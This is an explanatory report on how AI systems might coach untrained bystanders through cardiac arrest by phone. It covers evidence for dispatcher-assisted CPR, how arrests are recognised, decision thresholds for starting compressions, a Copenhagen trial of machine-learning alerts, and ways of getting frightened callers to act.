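# How AI should coach untrained people through emergencies

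## Remote coaching of untrained helpers: how it works and whether it helps

Remote emergency coaching guides a lay helper (a person at the scene with no medical training) through first aid from a distance, usually by telephone, until professionals arrive. Its best-studied use is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood and the person becomes unresponsive and no longer breathes normally. A bystander can treat it with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which uses chest compressions, with or without rescue breaths, to keep some blood moving. In dispatcher-assisted CPR, also called telephone CPR, a dispatcher (the person who answers the emergency call and sends the ambulance) talks the caller through it. The caller is then the lay helper, and is often a relative of the patient.

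AI systems are now entering emergency call centres, and some, including ChatCPR, can give CPR instructions themselves. The demands of this work are easiest to see in a single call.

### One call, from the address to the ambulance

A woman calls the emergency number because her husband has slid off his chair at breakfast. The dispatcher asks for the address first, so that an ambulance can set out even if the line drops.

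The dispatcher then asks whether he is awake and whether he is breathing normally. If the caller answers no to both, the dispatcher treats the case as a cardiac arrest. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 studies of real calls. One of them, from South Korea, concluded that a protocol built on just these two criteria may shorten the time to detection. The second question includes the word "normally" because a person whose heart has stopped may still gasp now and then (agonal breathing). Callers mistake the gasps for breathing, and dispatchers miss some arrests as a result.

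She is now told to put the phone on speaker, get him flat on his back on the floor, kneel beside his chest, place her hands and push. Some calls fail at this point because the caller cannot move the patient. In an American study in the same review, this was one of the two main barriers. The other was that the call never reached a dispatcher able to give CPR instructions.

Once the caller has started chest compressions, the dispatcher's job changes from explaining to coaching. The dispatcher counts aloud to set the pace, asks her to count too, tells her to push harder, and finds out whether anyone else in the house can take over when she tires. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the research behind national resuscitation guidelines, advises dispatchers to wait until compressions have started before asking about an automated external defibrillator (AED), a device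 that gives its user spoken instructions for delivering a shock to the heart. If no AED is at hand, dispatchers should offer help with fetching one only when more than one rescuer is present (Bray, Smyth and colleagues, 2025, *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*). A lone helper would have to stop compressions to fetch it.

The dispatcher stays on the line until the ambulance crew are in the room and take over. Until then the helper keeps going.

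### A coach without hands, a helper without training

The dispatcher knows what to do but cannot act at the scene and, on an ordinary call, cannot see it. All the dispatcher's information comes from the helper's answers and whatever sounds the phone picks up. The helper can see and act, but lacks the training to interpret what she sees and may be terrified. Some callers are not in the same room as the patient.

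This makes coaching a different task from answering a medical question. A correct answer helps only if the listener turns it into a movement, at the right place on the chest and within seconds. The coach also has to find out whether the movement happened, and must rely on the account of someone who has just tried it for the first time. Video calls can let the coach see some of what is happening, and Imbriaco and colleagues list them among the measures that might improve dispatcher-assisted CPR.

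### What the hands have to do

Under resuscitation guidelines for adults, the helper places the heel of one hand on the lower half of the breastbone, with the other hand on top. The helper pushes down at least 5 centimetres but no more than about 6, at 100 to 120 compressions a minute, and lets the chest rise fully after each push so that the heart can refill. Pauses are harmful because compressions gradually build up the pressure that drives blood into the heart's own arteries, and Bray and colleagues note that this pressure drops to near zero when compressions stop.

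ILCOR recommends that dispatchers tell callers to give adults in cardiac arrest chest compressions without rescue breaths. This is a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. Four randomised trials compared dispatcher instructions with and without rescue breaths, and none found a difference in the survival outcomes it measured. Observational studies have had conflicting results. ILCOR gave more weight to good compressions and to getting more bystanders to attempt CPR than to rescue breaths, and it thought that omitting the breaths might make people more willing to act. ILCOR still lists as an open question how to adapt the instructions when the arrest follows choking or drowning.

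Using an AED takes less skill. The helper switches it on and sticks two pads to the bare chest. The device analyses the heart's rhythm and, only if a shock can correct it, either gives the shock or tells the helper to press a button. It then tells the helper to resume compressions. Lay people have taken emergency instructions from these machines for decades, but AEDs use a fixed script and, unlike a telephone coach, measure the heart directly.

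All of this has to happen quickly. Imbriaco and colleagues give the usual figure, that survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute without intervention, but do not say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the remaining chance. If a patient has a 60% chance of survival at collapse, losing 10 percentage points a minute leaves 10% after five minutes, while losing 10% of the remaining chance each minute leaves about 35%. The American Heart Association's 2005 guidelines gave the same range for one favourable group, people whose collapse somebody witnessed and whose heart was in a shockable rhythm. They put the loss for this group at only 3 to 4% a minute when a bystander gives CPR. Neither range is a safe guide to cardiac arrests in general, which 8 to 13% of patients survive. On any reading, though, it matters a good deal if a helper starts three minutes sooner.

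### Whether telephone instructions save lives

King County, Washington, ran one of the first telephone CPR programmes in the early 1980s. The idea spread well before it was shown to work, and a 2010 systematic review still found only limited evidence for it. CPR guidelines gave dispatchers a formal role only after 2010. Many dispatch centres, especially in poorer countries, still have no formal programme.

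In ILCOR's current guidance, Bray and colleagues keep the strong recommendation that dispatchers give CPR instructions for adults in cardiac arrest, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. They did not review survival again in 2025. The recommendation dates from 2019 and rests on *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Dispatcher-Assisted CPR* (Nikolaou, Dainty and colleagues, 2019), which found 33 studies covering 544,037 cases. None was a randomised trial. The reviewers judged one study to be at low risk of bias, 16 at moderate risk and 16 at high risk, mainly because most did not adjust for differences between the groups they compared.

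Olasveengen, Mancini and colleagues (2018) reported the pooled results for ILCOR in *Emergency Care*. The table shows the most informative ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio above 1 favours dispatcher instructions.

| Comparison | Outcome | Patients | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions offered or not offered | Bystander gives CPR | 192,734 | 3.10 (2.25–4.25), unadjusted |
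| Instructions offered or not offered | Survival to hospital discharge | 14,139 | 1.23 (0.99–1.53), unadjusted |
| Instructions offered or not offered | Good neurological survival at discharge | 5,533 | 1.70 (1.21–2.37), unadjusted |
| Instructed CPR or no bystander CPR | Good neurological survival at discharge | 35,921 | 1.54 (1.35–1.76), adjusted |
| Instructed CPR or CPR begun without instructions | Good neurological survival at one month | 78,112 | 1.00 (0.91–1.08), adjusted |

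The firmest finding, in the first row, is that about 269 more patients in every 1,000 receive CPR from a bystander when dispatchers offer instructions. They also receive it sooner. In one Japanese cohort of 4,306 patients, the median time to bystander CPR was 4 minutes with the offer and 11 without. The gain in survival is much smaller and much less certain. The third row shows 14 more patients per 1,000 leaving hospital with good brain function, with an interval of 4 to 27.

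Confounding affects the last two rows in opposite directions. Patients who get no bystander CPR tend to have a worse outlook, so an unadjusted comparison with them makes the instructions look more effective than they are. Such a comparison makes the instructions look harmful when the other group is patients whose bystander started unprompted, because those patients tend to have a better outlook. Nikolaou and colleagues found an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.73 for good neurological survival at one month against unprompted bystanders, and the disadvantage disappeared after adjustment. However, researchers can adjust only for what was recorded, and the studies that adjusted did so for between 4 and 11 factors.

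The best-known study of improving telephone CPR across a whole region was done in Arizona. Bentley Bobrow, an emergency physician, and colleagues trained staff at all nine of the state's regional dispatch centres, according to the medical news service MDedge. Among other changes, dispatchers began telling callers to start compressions instead of asking whether anyone was willing to do them (Medical Xpress, 2014). The study, published in 2016, was a prospective before-and-after comparison that linked 911 recordings to hospital records for two centres serving nearly two thirds of Arizona's population, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

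The researchers compared 798 patients from before the change with 1,536 from after it. The share who received telephone CPR rose from 43.5% to 52.8%, and the median time to the first compression fell from 256 to 212 seconds. Survival to hospital discharge rose from 9.1% to 12.0% (adjusted odds ratio 1.47, 1.08 to 2.02), and survival with good function rose from 5.6% to 8.3%.

These results are good, but the training probably does not explain the whole gain in survival. About 9 more patients in 100 received telephone CPR, and about 3 more in 100 survived. If the additional CPR alone explained the gain, it would have saved one in three of the additional patients who received it. Patient-level studies find an odds ratio of around 1.6, which would mean saving closer to one in twenty. Earlier compressions for the other patients may explain some of the difference. The rest could be due to chance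 or to the state's other efforts to improve cardiac care at the time, and a before-and-after study cannot separate these explanations.

*Telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation is independently associated with improved survival* (2018), a second Arizona analysis, compares patients with each other over 2011 to 2014. Of the 2,310 adults, 32.8% received no CPR before the ambulance came, 23.8% received it from a bystander who began without instructions, and 43.4% received telephone CPR. Compared with no CPR, the adjusted odds ratio for survival was 1.51 for CPR begun without instructions and 1.64 for telephone CPR, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Patients therefore did about as well with coached bystanders as with those who started on their own. This fits the ILCOR figures and suggests that instructions help chiefly by producing CPR where there would have been none.

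The case for telephone CPR is therefore strong on how it works but weak on how much it helps. It supports giving instructions but provides little guidance on how to give them. ILCOR looked separately at ways of improving the instructions, and Bray and colleagues report that the research did not support even a good practice statement, the committee's term for expert opinion where there is little direct evidence.

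### Three places for an AI

An AI can take part in this work from three positions, and they differ in what the AI replaces.

In the first position, AI assists the dispatcher. Software follows the call, transcribes or translates it, or alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest, and a human still does the talking. Seattle has used such a system on live medical calls since 2023. The city's fire department did not tell the public for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). In November 2026 it emerged that a 2019 memo had warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that the department had gone ahead without addressing the warning. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts have called for the system to be suspended until the city completes a public evaluation. The caller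 does not hear the AI, but she still depends on it if the dispatcher trusts its alerts or takes the lack of one as a sign that there is no arrest.

In the second, the AI answers in the dispatcher's place. The existing examples are narrow, and none has the job of talking anyone through chest compressions. In New Orleans, the tool can answer a 911 call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a car crash that somebody has already reported, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). If the caller is reporting the same crash, the system gives an update; anyone with a different emergency goes to a person. The district had used the tool for about two years when a newspaper headline caused alarm in the summer of 2026 by announcing that AI would answer the city's 911 calls. Other short-staffed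 centres use AI for their non-emergency calls, as Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes. A regional centre in Massachusetts announced a phased start in August, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

In the third position, the AI coaches through the helper's own phone, before an emergency call or without one. It can't send an ambulance, has no colleague beside it to help, and may not know where the patient is, so part of its coaching is getting the helper to call the emergency number. But the helper doesn't have to wait in a queue, and the AI can coach in places where no dispatcher offers CPR instructions.

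Outcome studies show the clearest benefit when coached CPR is compared with no CPR. An AI on the phone of someone who would otherwise have stood by could in principle provide that whole benefit. If it replaces a trained dispatcher, it can at best match or slightly improve on a service that already works. If a helper consults it first and calls an ambulance three minutes later, it may do harm even if its instructions are accurate.

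Call centres have adopted AI cautiously. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only considering AI, so actual use must be lower, perhaps by a lot. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

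In an earlier survey, a quarter of the centres that had already adopted AI used it for live transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. Demand was higher, with 55% of respondents saying translation would lighten their workload and 49% saying the same of automated triage, the two most common answers. Triage means judging how urgent a call is, so an AI that does it already handles the first step of the breakfast-table call, the two questions that everything afterwards depends on.

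## Recognising the emergency and acting before it is certain

At the start of the call, the dispatcher asks whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher starts CPR instructions without a pulse check or a diagnosis. Imbriaco and colleagues note that Hong Kong's protocol is named "No-No-Go" after this rule.

Bray and colleagues strongly recommend that dispatch centres use a standard algorithm or criteria to decide immediately whether a patient is in cardiac arrest, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. They also advise centres to look for ways to miss fewer arrests, but give no similar advice about reducing false alarms.

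Researchers have tried to improve on the second question, for instance by having the caller lay a hand on the patient's stomach to feel for breaths. ILCOR reviewed 60 articles on recognition in 2023. According to the American Red Cross guideline *Dispatcher/Telecommunicator-Assisted CPR*, none of the breathing checks did better than the two questions, and no randomised trial had compared them.

### Why gasping defeats the second question

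Callers rarely describe agonal breathing as gasping. They say that the patient is barely breathing, or is sighing, gurgling, moaning or snorting, according to *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing*. The paper cites reports of agonal breathing in as many as 55% of witnessed arrests. The true share is probably higher, because researchers relied only on callers' descriptions in old recordings.

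A literature review, *Telephone-assisted CPR*, cites a study in which dispatchers gave CPR instructions in over 92% of arrests where the patient was not breathing, but in only 23% of those where the patient had agonal breathing (gasping). Patients who gasp have survived more often than those who do not, so the arrests that dispatchers tend to miss include many with a better chance of survival.

*Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) examines 21 Copenhagen calls, including 13 in which the dispatcher missed a cardiac arrest. Once a caller said that the patient was breathing, dispatchers tended to leave the cardiac arrest protocol and turn to first aid or the medical history. One man reported that his father-in-law was unresponsive but breathing. The dispatcher asked whether the chest was moving and whether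 it was moving properly. "I would think so," the man said, and the dispatcher dropped the protocol. In another call, a nursing home employee described a resident as "fairly unconscious" and breathing now and then, with pauses. This is much like a textbook description of agonal breathing, but the dispatcher was talking to a fellow professional and hung up without mentioning CPR.

*How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) examined 375 Western Australian calls that call-takers had handled as cardiac arrests, and sorted the callers' descriptions into 23 categories. The call-takers' scripted question was whether the patient was breathing, without the word "normally". To help a coach interpret vague answers, the table gives some of the callers' answers and the share of those patients whom the ambulance crew found to be in arrest.

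| Caller's description | Calls | Confirmed arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 92 | 97.8% |
| Not breathing | 265 | 86.8% |
| Unsure | 56 | 76.8% |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 68.8% |
| Gasping | 11 | 63.6% |

Almost half of the callers who said the patient was breathing also said at another point that the patient was not. The percentages are too high to apply to unconscious patients in general, because the study included only calls that the call-takers had already recognised as arrests. The findings are still good evidence that a "yes" or an "I don't know" about an unconscious person's breathing should not be taken to rule out an arrest. The dispatch protocol used in those calls already treats uncertain breathing as a reason to assume an arrest.

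### How often and how fast dispatchers recognise an arrest

Drennan, Geri and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Dispatch*, reviewed 47 studies of how often dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. In the median study, dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests, with a range across studies of 46% to 98%. Some of this spread arose because some studies counted every emergency call and others counted only calls about unconscious patients. They found no obvious difference between protocols, or between dispatchers with and without a medical background.

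The median specificity, the share of patients not in cardiac arrest whom dispatchers correctly identify as such, was 99%. Arrests are so rare among emergency calls that even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms. The problem was most extreme in the one study of children, where specificity was 96% and only 4% of those identified as being in arrest actually were.

Targeted training seems to help dispatchers recognise gasping (agonal breathing) as a sign of cardiac arrest. In one study that Drennan and colleagues reviewed, dispatchers received teaching, simulation practice and feedback. Afterwards, they misread agonal breathing in 10% of arrests, down from 25%, and recognised 95% of arrests, up from 89%.

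Dispatchers usually take between one and two minutes to recognise a cardiac arrest. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024) gives a median of 54 seconds for Copenhagen calls from 2014. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), a later trial in the same city, measured a mean of 1.7 minutes, and CPR instructions began after about two and a half. The two recognition times are not directly comparable, because the later one includes about 15 seconds in which the police operator passed the call on, and a few slow calls raise a mean more than a median.

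### How sure is sure enough

A rule this blunt leads dispatchers to order CPR for people who do not need it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the stakes on each side. Let p be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Let B be the benefit of starting CPR if the arrest is real, and H the harm of starting it if it is not, both measured as a change in the chance of survival. Compared with doing nothing, starting CPR then changes the patient's expected chance of survival by

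pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive whenever p is greater than

p* = H / (H + B)

which is the action threshold, the probability of an emergency above which acting does more good than waiting.

Suppose CPR adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival in a real arrest (B = 0.05), and compressions do as much harm as 2 deaths per 10,000 people who did not need them (H = 0.0002). The threshold is then 0.0002 / 0.0502, or about 0.4%. With these numbers, a coach should tell the rescuer to start CPR if there is at least a 1 in 250 chance that the heart has stopped.

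B matches the rough estimate that bystander CPR saves one in twenty of the additional patients who receive it. Nobody has measured H directly, but several studies have counted injuries.

### What unneeded compressions do to people

The most careful count of injuries from unneeded compressions comes from King County, Washington. *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (White and colleagues, 2010) followed 1,700 adults for whom dispatchers had begun CPR instructions. Of these, 762 (45%) were not in arrest, and 313 of that group received chest compressions. Hospital records, a telephone survey and other sources gave complete outcomes for 247 of the 313. Twenty-nine (12%) had discomfort, and six (2%) had an injury that the compressions had probably or possibly caused. Five of those six had a fracture, and none of the 247 had an injury to an internal organ.

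Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest...*, pooled this study with four others, covering 1,031 patients. They counted injuries in fewer than 1% and found no deaths that the original researchers attributed to compressions. The injury figure is probably too low. It includes fewer injuries from the King County cohort than White and colleagues reported, and fire department records were the only source for 417 Japanese patients. The pooled studies also include 26 patients in Yokohama, two of whom had internal bleeding, one in the windpipe and one from a minor tear in the stomach lining. Williamson and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low.

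These counts allow a rough check on H. If 2.4% of people suffer an injury, usually a fracture, and one such injury is counted as a hundredth as bad as a death, H is 0.00024, close to the value in the example. However, no deaths in 1,031 people is still compatible with a true death rate of up to about 0.3%, and CPR may add less than 5 points. The next table shows how much the threshold changes if the death rate is higher or the benefit of CPR is smaller.

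| Benefit if the arrest is real (B) | Harm if it is not (H) | Action threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 5.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 13.0% |

In King County, 55% of the patients for whom dispatchers began instructions were in arrest, far above even the figure in the last row. White and colleagues concluded that their results support an assertive programme. By the same reasoning, a high share of false alarms does not mean that a centre is badly run. In a Singapore study that Imbriaco and colleagues include, 40% of the arrests that dispatchers identified were false alarms. About half of the patients in these false alarms went on to receive CPR, and the researchers found no reported complications.

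H may still be incomplete, because someone who is pressing on a chest is not treating the actual problem, such as low blood sugar or a blocked airway. The Singapore study is the only one of the five in Williamson's review with a comparison group. Of the patients not in arrest, 15% of those who received compressions died in hospital, compared with 9% of those who did not. The gap could be due to chance, or to callers being more willing to press on the chests of people who looked worse, but it is not reassuring. Most patients in the review received compressions for less than five minutes, and a mistake could last much longer where an ambulance takes half an hour.

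### When one more question is worth its seconds

A coach should ask a question before ordering compressions, because at this stage a question causes little delay and resolves much of the uncertainty. Without questions, the 0.4% threshold from the illustrative numbers seems to lead to an absurd result. In the Copenhagen trial, 1,110 of 169,049 emergency calls (0.66%) concerned a cardiac arrest, so a coach who could ask nothing would have to order compressions on every call, including those about minor injuries such as a sprained ankle.

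A question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change what the coach does. If the coach would order CPR whatever the caller says, the question only causes delay. If one answer would lead the coach to hold off, there is something to gain, and it depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of people not in arrest whom the answer would correctly spare. Let m be the share of real arrests that it would wrongly clear, and D the survival lost while the caller finds out. Asking first is better than starting at once when

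(1 − p)sH > p[mB + (1 − m)D]

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the harm to people who really are in arrest. The answer wrongly rules out some of them, and the rest wait longer for help.

Suppose, in the same illustration, that the benefit of CPR shrinks by a tenth for each minute of delay. A ten-second delay then reduces the benefit by 0.05 × 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.0008. At the start of a call, with p at 0.66%, a ten-second question that always gives the right answer avoids about 36 times as much harm as it causes, so "Is he awake?" is obviously worth asking.

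Now suppose the caller has answered no to both questions and p has risen to 50%. Asking the same perfect question now does about four times as much harm as good. The break-even point is about 19%, and above that the coach should have the caller start CPR even if ten more seconds would bring certainty.

Real questions do more harm than this because the answers can be wrong. If the answer wrongly rules out just one arrest in twenty, the break-even point falls to about 6%, because a patient whose arrest is missed loses the whole benefit of CPR, not just ten seconds of it. In the case of the son-in-law in Copenhagen, the dispatcher's further questions about the chest took only a few seconds, and the real harm came from a wrong answer that the dispatcher believed.

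The exact percentages depend on made-up inputs, but the pattern holds for any small H. The first two questions do little harm on average because most callers' answers rule out an arrest. Once the patient is known to be unconscious, the delay from a third question about breathing is much more harmful. A coach who wants to know more can often ask while the caller is getting the patient flat on the floor, without causing a delay.

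### Software that detects arrests from the call

If dispatchers miss one cardiac arrest in five, software that analyses the call might catch some of those. The Copenhagen emergency service tested this in a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019. The model processed the conversation live and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once.

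Blomberg and colleagues compared the two groups on 654 calls in which the model had flagged an arrest that a national registry later confirmed.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

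None of these differences was statistically significant. By a simple calculation, the effect on recognition could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better.

The model flagged 85.0% of arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group that saw alerts, the alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have caught 54 more arrests.

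The trial's design partly explains why so little of this advantage reached patients. Only calls that the model had flagged were eligible, and on those calls dispatchers without alerts already recognised nine in ten arrests. The researchers had planned the sample size around a difference of 10 percentage points, but even a perfect tool could have raised recognition by only 9.5.

The alerts were also usually wrong. Only 17.8% of them concerned a real arrest, compared with 55.8% of the cases that dispatchers judged to be arrests. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and seeing more than four false alerts for every true one may have taught them to distrust the system. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared and 22 seconds after a suppressed one would have appeared, so the alerts hardly sped them up. The researchers thought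 in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, so they could have applied what they learned from alerts to calls without them.

A dispatcher can be right to ignore a 17.8% alert, even though that is more than forty times the illustrative action threshold of 0.4%, because the dispatcher often knows something that overrides the average, such as that the patient has just spoken. The example also leaves out the extra ambulances. Acting on every alert would have sent out 1,519 more with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. If recognition adds 5 percentage points to survival, that is around 560 ambulance runs for each life saved. A health service might well accept this, but it would have to weigh the extra runs against the lives saved, so H is higher for sending ambulances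 than for starting compressions.

No newer trial has settled the question. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published up to August 2026. Two were randomised trials, and only Copenhagen's was about recognising cardiac arrest. The other tested software that helped to rank patients when ambulances were short. The software raised the share of correct rankings from 62.5% to 68.3%, but Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias. Their review left out preprints and conference papers, where much AI research appears first.

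Observational studies since the trial suggest that the detection results were not due to chance. In a Swedish evaluation of software in live use, the model identified 86% of cardiac arrests, taking a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. In a follow-up in Copenhagen, the arrests that the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or a language barrier. Similar calls mislead dispatchers, as one would expect when both depend on the caller's words.

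The Copenhagen model is older than today's language models, so its accuracy is not the limit of what AI can do. The lesson about the person receiving the alert is less likely to become outdated. An AI that coaches the caller directly would not have to persuade a dispatcher, so it could give instructions within seconds of each detection. But there would also be no dispatcher to stop the false alerts, four in every five, from reaching callers. The two opening questions would have to filter them out instead.

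### Being unsure and sounding unsure

A coach that acts on probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning that 20% of the cases it rates at 20% turn out to be cardiac arrests, and likewise for every other value. Sensitivity and specificity do not measure calibration. A system could rank every call correctly by likelihood of arrest and still give probabilities ten times too low. With a threshold of 0.4%, it would then stay silent on patients whose true probability was 3%.

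Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies that developed new dispatch models had checked calibration. This check requires many calls at low predicted risks, where it matters most. If a system is calibrated, about 40 of every 10,000 calls it rates at 0.4% should be cardiac arrests, though chance alone could put the number anywhere from 28 to 52. With 500 such calls, the expected number is two, which is too few to reliably distinguish a well-calibrated system from a poorly calibrated one.

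The system does not need to sound as unsure as it is. The right action is the same whether the probability of an emergency is 30% or 95%, so the caller can hear the same instruction in the same tone. The percentage is useful to a dispatcher deciding what to send and to whoever reviews the call afterwards, but hearing it would do little for the caller except cause hesitation.

Experimental evidence suggests that lay people use an AI's medical answers differently when it expresses doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges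 such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

This is a good argument for hedging when someone is looking up a medical question at leisure, but it does not carry over well to a cardiac arrest. The participants had no patient in front of them, and the experiment counted wrong answers in either direction equally. In CPR, withholding compressions from someone in arrest does far more harm than giving them to someone who is not. Suppose that a hedge puts off one caller in ten, whether or not the arrest is real, and that p is 50%. On the illustrative numbers, the hedge then loses 250 times as much survival as it saves. An experiment that scores right and wrong answers equally cannot show this. A test of hedging in emergency coaching would need to measure whether people start compressions and how soon.

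Human call-takers vary their tone for reasons other than how certain they are. Perera, Birnie and colleagues (2023), in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, interviewed ten call-takers in Western Australia, who described changing their voices to convey urgency. One is harsher with callers when the patient is a newborn, and slower and gentler when someone has found a parent who may have been lying there for a while.

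### Firm instructions that can change

A coach can be firm without pretending to be certain if it tells the caller what would change the plan. For example, it might say, "Push hard on the middle of his chest. If he talks, or pushes you away, stop and tell me." The caller can start without deliberating, and the coach can find out that it was wrong from the only person who can see the patient. Perera and colleagues describe the same approach in call-taking, where staff presume that an unconscious patient with abnormal breathing is in cardiac arrest until something disproves it, such as the patient reacting to CPR. In effect, the compressions replace an extra question while treating the patient.

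The AI must give the caller a condition for stopping CPR that a gasp cannot meet. Callers sometimes resist CPR because abnormal breathing makes them think the patient is alive, so "stop if he breathes" would end many resuscitations that should continue. Speech and purposeful movement are safer signs for stopping.

The main objection to firm instructions is that they can hide errors. A caller who hears no doubt may not mention something that does not fit, and may go on pressing on the chest of a man who is groaning in protest. The Copenhagen transcripts analysed by Alfsen and colleagues give this some support. In several calls, the dispatcher had wrongly set the arrest protocol aside and returned to it only because the caller interrupted to say that the patient was getting worse. An AI that talks over its caller, or sounds too sure to contradict, would miss such corrections. Telling the caller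 when to stop partly answers the objection because it invites interruption, but only about the signs the coach mentions.

The argument for firmness applies only to telling callers to start CPR. If a 0.4% chance that CPR is needed is enough to start it, a coach must be more than 99.6% sure before telling a caller that it is not needed. Wrongly assuring a caller that "he's breathing, so just keep him comfortable" is the most harmful mistake a coach can make, and it is a real risk with AI, because chatbots have underestimated the urgency of emergencies in tests. If the coach sounds equally sure whether it advises for or against CPR, the caller can't tell that advice against it needs far stronger evidence. When the coach advises against CPR, it should therefore say what would change that advice and have the caller keep watching the patient's breathing.

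The argument also doesn't extend to every kind of first aid, because it depends on H being tiny compared with B. If an unneeded action does as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold rises to 50%, and another question or a second opinion may be well worth the delay.

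## Getting a frightened person to start and wording each step

Many callers do not perform CPR after a coach has decided on it. Imbriaco and colleagues give refusal rates of 23.5% to 50.3%, but these include callers who were unable to perform CPR even though they were willing. In up to 48% of cases, the caller was not at the scene.

*Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 655 Copenhagen calls in which the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, the caller was beside the patient and nobody had yet started CPR. Callers refused outright in 47 of these calls (7%) and could not move the patient in 160 (24%). A coach that treats every "I can't" as reluctance will often press someone who needs practical help.

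### What holds callers back

For *All sorts of colours of emotions*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 call-handlers from seven UK ambulance services. Nearly all named four obstacles: strong emotion, physical difficulty, doubt about whether the patient needs CPR, and fear of doing harm.

The main physical difficulty is getting the patient flat. One call-handler quoted a nine-stone (57 kg) caller who could not move a fifteen-stone (95 kg) man. In an American study that Imbriaco and colleagues reviewed, trouble repositioning the patient delayed CPR by an average of 90 seconds. In a Singapore study from the same review, the odds of survival were 0.8% lower for each extra second before the first compression. At that rate, a 90-second delay would roughly halve the odds, although the delay itself may not cause the whole drop.

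Smaller steps sometimes solve the problem. An Australian call-taker told Perera and colleagues that some callers insisted they could not move the patient, then managed it when given one step at a time. If that fails too, the coach should have the caller start compressions with the patient where he is. *Part 1* (Del Rios, Bartos and colleagues, 2025), the summary of the American Heart Association's current guidelines, even allows compressions on a patient lying face down if turning him would cause a significant delay.

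Callers who fear doing harm need an honest answer. The coach can say that a rib may crack, that ribs heal, and that without compressions the patient will almost certainly die. The coach shouldn't say "you can't hurt him", because injuries do happen. In an Iranian study, complications such as rib fractures occurred in 20% of cases before a telephone CPR programme began and in 14.3% afterwards. Some callers are more afraid of blame than of causing injury. One Australian call-taker tells callers that the two of them are doing this together and that it is fine not to know how.

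In about one call in five, the caller says the patient is already dead. These callers declined CPR in 38% of cases, compared with 10% of other callers, yet 15% of the patients they had given up on regained a heartbeat. Since "dead" is also a reliable sign of cardiac arrest, the coach should move to CPR instructions faster when a caller says it. UK call-handlers withhold those instructions only in narrow circumstances, such as when a caller volunteers that the body is cold and stiff in a warm room.

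According to the UK call-handlers, some care-home staff believe that the rule against lifting residents who have fallen also forbids CPR. A coach may have to tell them plainly that the rule does not apply when someone needs CPR.

### Panic is less of an obstacle than it sounds

In the Copenhagen calls, 211 of the 655 callers were emotionally stressed. Of these, 62% were crying, 38% were screaming and 49% were too upset to pay attention (some callers fit more than one description). Even so, compressions began in 76.8% of their calls, compared with 73.9% of the other calls.

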